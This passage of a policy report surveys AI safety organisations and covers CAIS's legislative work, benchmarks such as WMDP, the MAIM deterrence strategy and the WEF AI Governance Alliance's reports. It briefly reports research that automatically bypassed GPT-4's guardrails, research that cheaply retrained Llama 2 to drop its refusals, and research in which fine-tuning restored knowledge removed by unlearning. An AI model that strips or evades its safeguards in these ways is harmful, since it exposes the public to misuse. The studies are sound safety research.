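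Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe and might have to do so without Congress. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation. Smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions or working in a high-risk setting.

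The first point has some merit, because better algorithms keep lowering the computation needed for a given ability. But that is a reason to regulate smaller models as well as the largest ones. The second point fits the harms in the bill poorly, because a rule limited to high-risk settings, such as hospitals and power stations, would miss someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen.

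### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency, and Wiener built much of his next bill, SB 53, around it. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

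New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *The new frontier* that the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
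|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Survived | Survived |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Survived | No equivalent |
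| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's cost, then 30% (June 2024 version) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two laws kept the computing threshold, although it had been Newsom's main reason for the veto, but dropped the parts that would have let a state stop a release or send in an auditor. They mostly require companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and report accidents. Leading developers had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish such plans, so the laws mainly made an existing promise legally binding. This still matters, because a company can no longer drop its plan when a competitor does.

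The penalties also shrank. An early version of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million, but this limit was later cut to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For a model that cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation.

CAIS can claim only part of the credit for these laws. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group. The Action Fund did not. New York's law had separate authors and a separate campaign. The strongest evidence of CAIS's influence is the sequence of events. The Action Fund backed SB 1047, Newsom conceded that the bill had "magnified the conversation", and Wiener, the senator behind it, returned with SB 53, which kept some of its provisions. Without SB 1047 there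 might have been no panel of experts and no SB 53 in 2025. But any influence the Action Fund had on the final text came through Wiener, the other sponsors and the experts.

### Lobbying in Washington

The Action Fund has been registered to lobby the federal government since September 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* says it spent about $420,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, with $310,000 spent in-house and $110,000 through the firm Michael Best. An automated check on the same website could not confirm the figure, so it is only a rough guide. In 2024, the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists about half a million dollars. The two totals don't show whether its lobbying fell, because the 2024 figure may include work in California and excludes the Action Fund's own staff.

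In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund listed four federal priorities: American leadership in making AI chips, the security of computing power, preventing malicious use of AI, and American leadership of international cooperation on safety. It was also promoting a new proposal to prevent "catastrophic escalation".

These priorities differ greatly from SB 1047, the California bill that put duties on American developers. A policy on chip manufacturing would require little of those developers and may even benefit them. CAIS may have changed its priorities because Congress was unlikely to pass a bill like SB 1047, or because it believed competition between countries had become the greater danger. It still wants domestic regulation, though. Its *CAIS Newsroom* describes three campaigns in 2026 that enlist online creators, musicians and Hollywood to increase public pressure for it.

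### Measuring what models know

Newsom wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and benchmarks provide some of that evidence. A company's safety framework might also require stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain benchmark score. These scores are useful only if the questions measure something close to the danger and models still get some of them wrong.

CAIS released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) in March 2024 with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests models, and a group of academic and technical partners. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. It is a "proxy" because the questions cover knowledge related to building weapons or attacking computers, and specialists removed anything they thought too dangerous to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model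 can answer background questions on a dangerous subject, but not that it could guide someone through an attack.

The researchers also used WMDP to test *unlearning*, altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Their method reduced one small model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31% (guessing would give 25%). The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one percentage point. Other researchers later restored much of the lost knowledge by training altered models on a handful of unrelated examples. The method had hidden the knowledge more than erased it, which matters most for open models, because anyone can retrain them.

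Companies have used WMDP unevenly. In its model card for Grok 4 (August 2025), xAI reported 87% on the biology questions, 83% on chemistry and 79% on computer security. Scores this high leave little room to measure differences in how dangerous models are.

For biology, OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on harder tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio created with researchers from CAIS and elsewhere. It covers practical laboratory problems, for which textbook knowledge is often not enough. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% in April 2025. Both companies reported results from SecureBio's virology questions in system cards that year and used them when judging how dangerous their models were. That use is better evidence of CAIS's influence than a citation, though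 SecureBio deserves at least as much credit.

Humanity's Last Exam is a more famous benchmark, but it has less to do with danger. CAIS and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions at the limits of academic knowledge, in subjects from mathematics to classics. They tested each question on leading models, generally kept only those the models got wrong, and then had experts review them. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the final set of 2,500 questions.

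The low initial scores were therefore partly a result of the exam's design. When it came out in January 2025, the leading models scored below 10%. The following month, OpenAI reported 26.6% for its deep research tool, which could search the web. That November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. More capable models have since replaced all of these, so the scores show how quickly models improved on the exam but don't measure what AI can do in late 2026.

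FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's text-only answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's organisers put the figure at about 18% in their own review. At either rate, small differences between top models' scores in those subjects would be hard to interpret.

AI companies often quote the exam when they launch a model. Officials can learn something from it about the pace of progress, but being able to translate an ancient inscription does not make a model dangerous, so the exam is a poor basis for deciding when safeguards are necessary. WMDP and the virology test come closer to what that decision requires.

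CAIS has tried to encourage better tests and make the results easier to find. Its SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, in five prizes of $20,000 and three of $50,000, according to *CAIS Field Building*. In December 2025 it introduced an AI Dashboard of benchmark results in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. In 2026 the European Commission appointed Mantas Mazeika, a CAIS researcher who has worked on several of its benchmarks, to the scientific panel that advises on enforcing the AI Act. The panel can alert the EU's AI Office to a model that may pose systemic risk, a judgement that benchmarks can inform.

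### A computing cluster for outsiders

CAIS gives academics free access to a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips and has a team to support users, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*. By September 2025, it was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

The cluster is tiny by industry standards. Nvidia rates each A100 at up to 312 trillion operations per second for the kind of arithmetic used in training, which gives about 8 × 10^16 for the whole cluster. At that speed, reaching SB 1047's threshold would take about 40 years:

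10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^16) = 1.25 × 10^9 seconds

Researchers can still learn a great deal by probing models that someone else has trained. Andy Zou and colleagues used the cluster to find a way to automatically bypass the safety guardrails on GPT-4 and other systems. In another project, researchers retrained Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. CAIS notes that this result came up in the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. It also shows why SB 1047 was difficult for companies that publish weights, since a careful developer would have had to assume that strangers could cheaply remove its safeguards.

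The papers are probably the cluster's clearest benefit. Some of the research would have happened anyway, on university machines or with cloud computing credits, but 256 chips matter more to a university group than to a company that owns tens of thousands.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They defined superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and asked what rival states would do if one of them seemed about to build it.

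Their answer proceeds in four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate the others. If it lost control of the system, everyone might suffer. Its rivals would be in danger either way.
2. The rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They would have the means. They could bribe or recruit staff, use cyberattacks to spoil a training run, cut off power or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide and hard to defend.
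4. Each state would expect its own bid for dominance to provoke sabotage, so it would hold back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought the great powers were already in it. To make it more stable, they suggested that states agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities, and consider ways to verify what others were doing. They opposed a secret American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, arguing that China would notice it and respond.

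The strategy had two parts besides deterrence. Nonproliferation meant keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness included making more AI chips in the United States. The Action Fund's federal priorities closely match these two parts.

Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubted that the comparison with nuclear weapons works. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires a state to strike first, while its rival is still building an AI system. A preventive attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

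Detection is another problem. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an important advance in AI may be a software change that a few people know about. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that states could miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one. Models also improve gradually, so there is no obvious moment to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that sabotage would reliably work even if it came in time. A state could spread its computing over many sites, bury some of them and keep copies of the weights.

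In an August 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect information. A project of this size would involve many people and much equipment, so spies would have many ways to learn about it. They proposed a threshold that states could recognise, the point at which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves with little human help. On escalation, they argued that states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone acknowledges the temptation, and that reaching an understanding in advance is safer than improvising in a crisis.

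The last reply is persuasive as a prediction. States already sabotage one another's weapons programmes, as the United States and Israel are widely believed to have done in Iran with the Stuxnet computer worm. It is weaker as advice, because a public doctrine could make attacks on data centres seem more legitimate without making them easier to control. The reply on detection depends on how far self-improvement requires huge, visible facilities. A method that needs much less computing power could run in smaller facilities, which would be harder to detect and sabotage.

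Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether a government has adopted the idea, because governments do not announce plans for sabotage. Policies that match the other two parts would be easier to see, but they would be weak evidence of the paper's influence, because the United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Wang left Scale AI three months after publication to lead Meta's new superintelligence laboratory.

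### The Frontier Security Institute

On 2 June 2026, CAIS announced the Frontier Security Institute in Washington as a permanent base for its national security work. The institute's executive director, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the US Navy, advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security, and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, had been acting Secretary of Commerce.

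The institute calls itself an "independently governed affiliate" of CAIS, which pays for its work. A preview of its website, the Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, set out four projects in May 2026:

- combining findings from competing AI companies and passing them to the government without naming the source;
- designing tests of frontier models for particular national security uses, with Scale AI;
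- studying how frontier AI affects stability between nuclear powers;
- teaching federal policymakers about AI in a week-long certificate course, with George Mason University.

The case for the first project is that a trusted intermediary could help with three obstacles: competition law discourages companies from sharing findings with one another, a company may not want to speak publicly about threats its own systems have revealed, and the government lacks the expertise to keep up. But the institute understates how much work others are already doing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, agreed in 2025 to share information about certain risks, and CAISI already tests models for the US government. The institute also describes its third project as the first sustained research programme on AI and deterrence, although RAND was publishing on AI and nuclear stability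 in 2018.

The second project would give the institute the most direct influence, because a test that the Pentagon adopts can determine which products it buys. It also needs the most scrutiny, because Scale AI sells AI services to the Pentagon and would be helping to design tests for a market it sells in. CAIS also partnered with Scale AI on WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam, and CAIS's president, Devin Kim, worked at Scale AI before joining xAI.

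There is little public evidence of the institute's work in its first six months. As of 2 December 2026, CAIS had announced nothing about it in its newsroom since the launch, though it had reported new executives, research on AI wellbeing, a dashboard of wages lost to AI and the campaign against Anthropic. The institute may publish its work elsewhere, and briefings for intelligence agencies would not appear in a newsroom. The testing project should be easier to follow, because if the Pentagon used the framework to buy AI systems, its contracts and published guidance would probably refer to it.

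## What does the World Economic Forum's alliance produce, and who uses it?

The Alliance mainly publishes advice for governments and companies. It does not sponsor bills or build benchmarks. The World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* lists 19 reports and series from June 2023 to June 2026, two of which came from other expert groups at the Forum.

### How the Alliance writes a report

The Alliance originally had three working groups: Safe Systems and Technologies, Responsible Applications and Transformation (for industry), and Resilient Governance and Regulation. IBM Consulting helped to lead the first two and Accenture the third.

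The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024) lists the 17 people then on the Alliance's steering committee. Eleven came from companies, including Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three were academics, and three were ministers, from Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Nobody on the list represented a nonprofit campaign group, a trade union or a consumer body, although the Forum counts civil society among the Alliance's members.

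Consultants do much of the work on a report, and working group members contribute through interviews, workshops and comments on drafts. All seven "project fellows" on the Alliance's first safety paper were IBM employees. About 60 people in the working group commented on it. They came from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Tencent, from universities, and from a few nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, but none came from a ministry or regulator. Few other bodies could have persuaded engineers from Google and Huawei to comment on the same safety paper in 2024.

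Each report has a disclaimer that its conclusions do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum's members or partners, so a company being listed as a contributor does not mean that it endorses the report.

The Forum often publishes around its annual meeting in Davos, when ministers, executives and journalists are already paying attention. It released the alliance's first three papers there on 18 January 2024 (World Economic Forum, 2024), and published around the meeting again in January 2025 and January 2026.

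### The Presidio Recommendations

The 30 recommendations from the April 2023 summit came out that June, as the Alliance was starting. Sixteen concern the development and release of generative AI, five concern open research and international cooperation, and nine concern social progress.

Most of the proposals would be hard to oppose. Participants wanted clearer terminology, better public understanding of AI, more expertise inside governments and more computing resources for researchers in poorer regions. They also wanted people to know whether they are talking to a machine.

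In a recommendation that went much further, the World Economic Forum said policymakers and businesses should create a step-by-step review of AI models and products, before and after release, like the checks on new medicines and cars. An independent auditor or an international agency should oversee it, possibly with a system of certificates or licences. The summit's participants did not specify which models would need a review, what tests they would have to pass or who could stop a release. A month later, Anderljung and colleagues raised the idea of licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

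The lack of detail probably made agreement easier. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun both sat on the summit's steering committee about a month before they took opposite sides on CAIS's statement about extinction.

### One model in the Presidio AI Framework

The Alliance's most detailed advice for developers is the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), one of the three papers released at Davos. It divides the life of a generative AI model into phases and describes "guardrails", or precautions, for the people responsible for each. Different organisations may be responsible for different phases, as when a developer trains a language model and an insurer uses it to build a chatbot that answers questions about claims.

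*Data.* The developer records where its training material came from and whether any of it is private or under copyright. These records matter later because the developer may have to retrain the model if someone has a legal right to have their personal information deleted.

In the building phase, the developer designs, trains and refines the model, checks its performance and puts it through an audit. The Forum highlights two guardrails. In red teaming, testers try to make the model do things it shouldn't, such as reveal personal information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the developer uses that model to train the original one. The Forum acknowledges that red teams may miss unknown risks and that human feedback can introduce new biases.

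*Release.* The developer chooses one of five levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Here it keeps the model on its own computers and lets the insurer's software send requests to it. It can then watch for misuse, but outsiders can see little of how the model works. The developer also publishes documentation on the model's limits and restricts harmful uses through a licence or by blocking some requests.

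*Adaptation.* The insurer considers the risks of its own use and adapts the model, perhaps by training it further or letting it look up policy documents. After launch, the insurer checks for drift, where answers get worse as circumstances change. It also decides whether to put a hidden watermark in the chatbot's output.

During integration, the insurer connects the adapted model to its website. Customers now depend on the developer's and the insurer's earlier choices, but cannot see or change them.

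The Forum's main advice is to "shift left", a software engineering term for moving tests earlier in the process, or further left on a diagram of it. For example, if a developer removes personal information before training, an insurer using the model does not have to catch every answer that might reveal it. This is sensible, since one developer's precaution can protect all the companies that build on its model.

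The framework is less useful for deciding whether to release a model at all. Its advice depends on who controls the model and how open it is, whereas the Partnership on AI's guidance also depends on the model's capability. The framework sets no level of danger at which a developer should stop. The Forum mentions the model's eventual retirement in the introduction but includes no phase for it.

The working group promised a longer list of guardrails and a checklist for putting the framework into practice. Its later reports in the Forum's catalogue are about AI agents instead.

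### Advice to businesses and governments

The second paper from January 2024, *Unlocking Value from Generative AI*, is for executives choosing where to use the technology. It recommends putting each proposal through three "gates": whether it helps the business, whether the organisation has the staff, data and controls to run it, and whether the investment makes sense. The advice turns to consequences such as job losses only after these gates. The Alliance was therefore promoting adoption from the beginning, alongside its work on rules.

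The third paper, the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024), compares four approaches to regulation, with an example of each:

| Approach | How it works | Example | A weakness the Forum identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Stricter duties for more harmful uses | EU AI Act | Assessing risk can be complex |
| Rules-based | Detailed requirements | China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Rigid rules can cost more to follow |
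| Principles-based | Broad aims that organisations interpret | Canada's voluntary code | Organisations may interpret them inconsistently |
| Outcomes-based | Measurable results, with freedom over method | Japan's governance guidelines | Responsibility may be unclear |

The Forum recommends compatible standards, international coordination and "sandboxes", in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. It sets out the arguments, without choosing a side, on whether to concentrate on extinction or present harms and on whether open models are safer than closed ones. The Alliance would have struggled to choose a side on open models because both Meta and OpenAI are on its steering committee.

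Accenture and the governance group, which by then had more than 110 members, produced fuller advice in October 2024. The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) organises it under three headings.

"Harness past" means using existing law before writing new law. Officials should look for gaps and conflicting rules. A bank, for example, must collect detailed information about its clients to prevent money laundering, while privacy law requires it to collect as little as possible. Governments should also decide who is responsible when something goes wrong, taking into account how much control each company had.

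Under this heading, the Forum also discusses whether a country needs a dedicated AI regulator. Some people think the most capable models require one. Others fear that a single agency would be more open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Many of them prefer a council that coordinates existing regulators. The Forum suggests that governments first see what their existing regulators can do.

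"Build present" is about tools other than regulation. Governments could offer tax breaks for responsible practices, favour responsible suppliers when they buy AI, and pay for academic research that companies might neglect. "Plan future" covers training officials, watching for new risks and cooperating with other countries.

This is a useful checklist for a ministry starting from nothing, with real examples such as the body that coordinates Britain's digital regulators. It gives less help with hard choices. For example, the Forum explains both sides of the debate over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work and asks governments for clarity, but it doesn't recommend an answer. The Forum also encourages governments to promote existing frameworks to industry, and gives NIST's framework and its own Presidio AI Framework as examples.

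### Agents, playbooks and success stories

In September 2025 the Alliance and Accenture published *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, a playbook with nine "plays" for turning principles into practice. The plays include appointing AI governance leaders and being open about how the organisation responds to incidents. The World Economic Forum said that less than 1% of organisations had fully put responsible AI into practice. If that is roughly right, the many principles published since 2016 have changed company routines very little.

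The Alliance has written most about AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. It published an introduction to them in December 2024 and two more reports, all with the consulting firm Capgemini. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and setting, so that organisations can match their safeguards to the risk.

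The World Economic Forum (2025) illustrates this with a robot vacuum cleaner and a digital personal assistant. The vacuum cleaner makes some decisions itself but has little authority and works in a simple environment. The assistant may read private data and act for its user in several systems, so it needs much more scrutiny.

In *AI Agents in Action*, a World Economic Forum playbook published in May 2026, the Alliance and Capgemini distinguish what an agent can do from what an organisation has authorised it to do. Under the playbook's procedure, the organisation fills in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile before each deployment, which works like a written mandate.

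For an airline's refund agent, the profile might state which customer records the agent can read, how large a refund it can pay, when it must ask a person, who answers for its mistakes and when the airline must renew its permission. The airline would test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards. The Forum advises starting with tasks where mistakes are minor and reversible. It also warns that many agents may share one underlying model, so one flaw could affect them all at once.

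The playbook gives practical governance advice to companies that have already decided to use agents. It is meant for the people who build and run the systems, though a regulator could adopt the profile as a required record.

The Alliance also recognises successful uses of AI through its MINDS programme. *Proof over Promise*, a January 2026 report written with Accenture, draws lessons from them. According to The Tribune's *WEF report finds how leading organisations are transitioning from AI experimentation*, analysts examined hundreds of cases from more than 30 countries. The best organisations had redesigned work around cooperation between people and AI, improved their data and modernised their technology.

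Those habits may help, but a collection of successes cannot show how much, because companies whose projects failed may have done the same things. Comparing the winners with similar companies that got poor results would provide better evidence.

### From governance to adoption

The titles have changed considerably. Of the three papers in January 2024, one had "safe" in its title, one had "responsible" and one had "governance". None of these words appears in the titles of the seven reports from the first half of 2026:

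| Report | Written with | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof over Promise* (January) | Accenture | Move from experiments to wide use |
| *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (January) | Bain & Company | Invest in national strengths and find trusted partners abroad |
| *Organizational Transformation in the Age of AI* (March) | Accenture | Build AI into core work |
| *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (May) | Bain & Company | Balance domestic ownership with foreign partnerships |
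| *AI Agents in Action* (May) | Capgemini | Authorise each agent in writing |
| *Asia's Human-led AI Opportunity* (June) | Accenture | Keep people responsible for direction, judgement and results |
| *The AI-First Operating System* (June) | Kearney | Redesign the company around AI |

The playbook on agents shows that a title can exaggerate a change, but the working groups' names have changed in the same way as the titles. Safe Systems and Technologies is now Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities, and the industry group's name no longer includes "responsible". The governance group still exists, with over 120 members according to the World Economic Forum, but the Forum's latest annual report describes its purpose as developing practical frameworks for responsible adoption and innovation.

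In October 2024 the Alliance was advising governments on how to regulate AI. Both of its 2026 reports on sovereignty advise them on how to compete and where to invest. The Forum now says the Alliance "drives the global adoption of AI" that is transparent and accountable. The new name fits a body that promotes AI as well as one that discusses its rules.

There is a reasonable case for this, since by 2026 many governments had AI laws or strategies and companies needed help following them. An organisation can also learn more about safe use by running a small, well-supervised system than by reading principles. But the recent reports are less useful to a company deciding whether to use AI at all than to one that wants to use more of it.

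### Who has used the Alliance's reports?

The Forum calls the Alliance a "sounding board" for policymakers. Digital Watch's profile *World Economic Forum*, written in the Forum's own voice, lists engagement with the EU AI Act and with AI strategies in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan, China and the African Union, but names no provision that changed as a result.

The Alliance's publications are unlikely to have had a large effect on the AI Act, given their dates. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, a month before the Alliance published its first three papers, and the Act was in force before the October 2024 report. The Presidio Recommendations came out before that agreement, but after the Commission and Parliament had settled their main positions.

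The World Economic Forum's timeline of the Alliance's work lists only launches, reports and meetings. It does not name any government or company as a user of that work. The Partnership on AI, by contrast, uses its timeline to name organisations that it thinks followed its advice, so others can check.

Companies visibly use the reports to promote themselves. Capgemini co-wrote the November 2025 paper on agents, and its *AI safe systems and technologies* presents the paper as "our latest report". This helps Capgemini show potential clients that it understands agents, but it is not evidence that anyone else has adopted the paper.

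Governments also use the Forum to publicise their own policies. At Davos in January 2026, Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who had been on the Alliance's steering committee, announced a governance framework for AI agents that Singapore's officials had written. Contact through the Alliance may have helped the two sides exchange ideas, but that would be a much weaker form of influence than a government adopting the Alliance's text.

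### The procurement guidelines

The Forum had more success with a government before the Alliance existed. In 2018 and 2019 its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution worked on guidelines for public bodies that buy AI. The team included people on loan from the UK government's Office for AI, the consulting firm Deloitte, and the software companies Salesforce and Splunk. The Forum published a draft in September 2019, and the UK government agreed to test it.

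The UK government published its own *Guidelines for AI procurement* in June 2020, with ten main considerations. Under the guidelines, officials should describe the problem they want to solve instead of specifying a product, check their data before inviting bids, and assess the risks as well as the benefits. They should avoid systems that nobody can explain and contracts that tie them to one supplier, and plan for testing and maintenance after the purchase. The Forum released a longer international toolkit, *AI Procurement in a Box*, the same month.

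Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 records that the Crown Commercial Service, the central buying agency, used these guidelines to design a purchasing system for AI. Suppliers had to pass a basic ethics assessment to join the system and bid for contracts. The Forum also tried out its toolkit in Brazil, with the São Paulo metro and a large public hospital.

The guidelines did not become law, and public bodies could buy AI without following them. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied the rules and guidance available to local councils and still found no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. By then the guidelines were one document among many, and a small council may not have had staff with the time or knowledge to apply them.

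The project still got much further than the Alliance's reports appear to have, probably because it had a narrower purpose. It concerned one task that officials already had to perform, and a government helped with the writing and then published a version under its own name. Similarly, the Forum and Singapore produced a self-assessment guide for companies in January 2020. The October 2024 report, however, was for all governments, so no particular ministry had to act on it.

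The companies' part in the project is harder to judge. Salesforce and Splunk knew how suppliers respond to a tender, which is useful to an inexperienced buyer. But they also sold software to governments, so they had an interest in governments buying more technology. The advice against depending on one supplier suggests that they did not simply write rules to suit themselves.

### Seats without voters

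Critics of multistakeholder governance object to companies having that kind of role in public decisions. Harris Gleckman, a former United Nations official, made the argument at length in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018). Ministers answer to parliaments and voters, while executives answer to shareholders. When both make decisions together as "stakeholders", a company gains a say in public policy even though citizens have no way to remove it.

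Gleckman also objected that whoever convenes such a group decides who counts as a stakeholder, usually without a public procedure, and that the people most affected may not be invited. If the group's advice does harm, nobody is clearly liable for it. In September 2019 hundreds of civil society organisations made a similar complaint to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, about a partnership agreement the UN had signed with the Forum. They feared it would give large companies privileged access to an institution meant for states.

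The Alliance's first steering committee fits this description closely. The Forum chose the members, companies held almost two-thirds of the seats, and no organisation of workers or consumers had one. The Forum's own paper on generative AI governance mentions criticism that technical standards can move regulatory power from governments to private bodies, and fears that regulators will be captured when they work closely with industry.

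The Alliance only gives advice, which governments can ignore. There is little documented evidence that they have adopted it, which suggests that they have kept their independence. However, the Forum claims to shape regulation, and the more influence the Alliance has, the more it matters who wrote its advice.

The Forum has a better argument about countries that would otherwise have little say in AI governance. Most of the largest AI developers are in the United States or China, and groups of rich countries such as the G7 have written some of the main international principles. A minister from a small country may have few chances to question those developers directly. Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's work on AI, warned in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies* that poorer countries could fall further behind, and called on the Forum's partners to contribute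 resources such as data, models and computing power.

Rwanda is the best example. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, was on the steering committee with senior figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A Rwandan centre in the Forum's network had also helped the ministry prepare the national AI policy that the cabinet approved in April 2023, shortly before the Alliance began. That work was closer to the procurement project than to a general report, because it helped a government with its own policy.

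However, Rwanda was the only low-income country on the committee. The other two ministers came from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the world's richest countries per person. A seat also lets a minister speak, but it doesn't provide the computing power or trained staff that Li was asking for.

Poorer governments can now also be heard at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, so they do not need the Forum to choose them. The Forum can still offer direct access to the heads of AI companies. Governments could accept those meetings without letting the companies help write advice on regulation.

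## Do funders and company ties shape what they say?

Companies help fund the Partnership and the Forum. GovAI and CAIS rely on philanthropists, some of whom have invested in AI companies. Critics often call the danger "capture", but they use the word for several accusations, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Three versions of the charge

- *Changed conclusions.* An organisation softens or drops a finding because a backer would dislike it.
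- *Missing topics.* Everything it publishes may be honest, but it avoids subjects that are awkward for its backers, or the backers pay only for people who already share their concerns.
- *Borrowed reputation.* Its publications may be unaffected, but a company looks more responsible for belonging to it or paying for it.

| Version | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conclusions | Drafts or emails in which a finding became milder after a backer objected | Findings that would cost a backer money, or support for a law that a backer opposes |
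| Missing topics | Silence on the subjects where backers have most at stake | Regular work on those subjects |
| Borrowed reputation | Companies that cite their membership when they argue against regulation | Public criticism of the companies by the organisation or its members |

None of these is regulatory capture in the strict sense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as requiring both a policy that harms the public interest and industry influence that led to it. By this definition, a think tank that flatters its donors is not an example of capture unless policy gets worse as a result.

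Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 about how companies influence American policy. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Some added that think tanks are open to the same pressures as universities. A former congressional staffer said that companies can back researchers whose sincere beliefs already suit them. This kind of influence doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so it can exist even when researchers are sincere.

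The interviews indicate what informed people suspect, but the sample was small and not random, and the counts do not measure how often each method succeeds. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The research also came from the same small circle as much of the work it bears on. Wei and colleagues did it at RAND, which had received Open Philanthropy money for AI research, and they thank Markus Anderljung of GovAI for his comments.

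Later papers express more alarm. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, call AI companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks, argues that large technology companies affect how everyone else understands AI safety. This extends the missing-topics charge to a whole field. The charge is hard to test at that scale, but easier to test for a single organisation.

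### The statement on risk scores

In 2018 California passed SB 10, a law that would have ended cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms that score how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. That November the Partnership's staff asked its academic members to contribute to a joint statement for the state's Judicial Council, which had to address bias in the tools.

Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, described what followed in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). The lab belonged to the Partnership, but Ochigame and several colleagues opposed risk scores altogether. They thought the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. In December they urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to take the lab out of the Partnership. Ito kept it in, but complained to the co-chair of a hedge fund that "they water down stuff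 we try to say".

Ochigame argued that technology companies can accept voluntary principles, or laws that require technical adjustments, but not bans, and that talk of "ethical AI" directs attention to the adjustments. Ochigame also recalled a meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, one of the Partnership's first co-chairs, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort. Both claimed to have started with better intentions.

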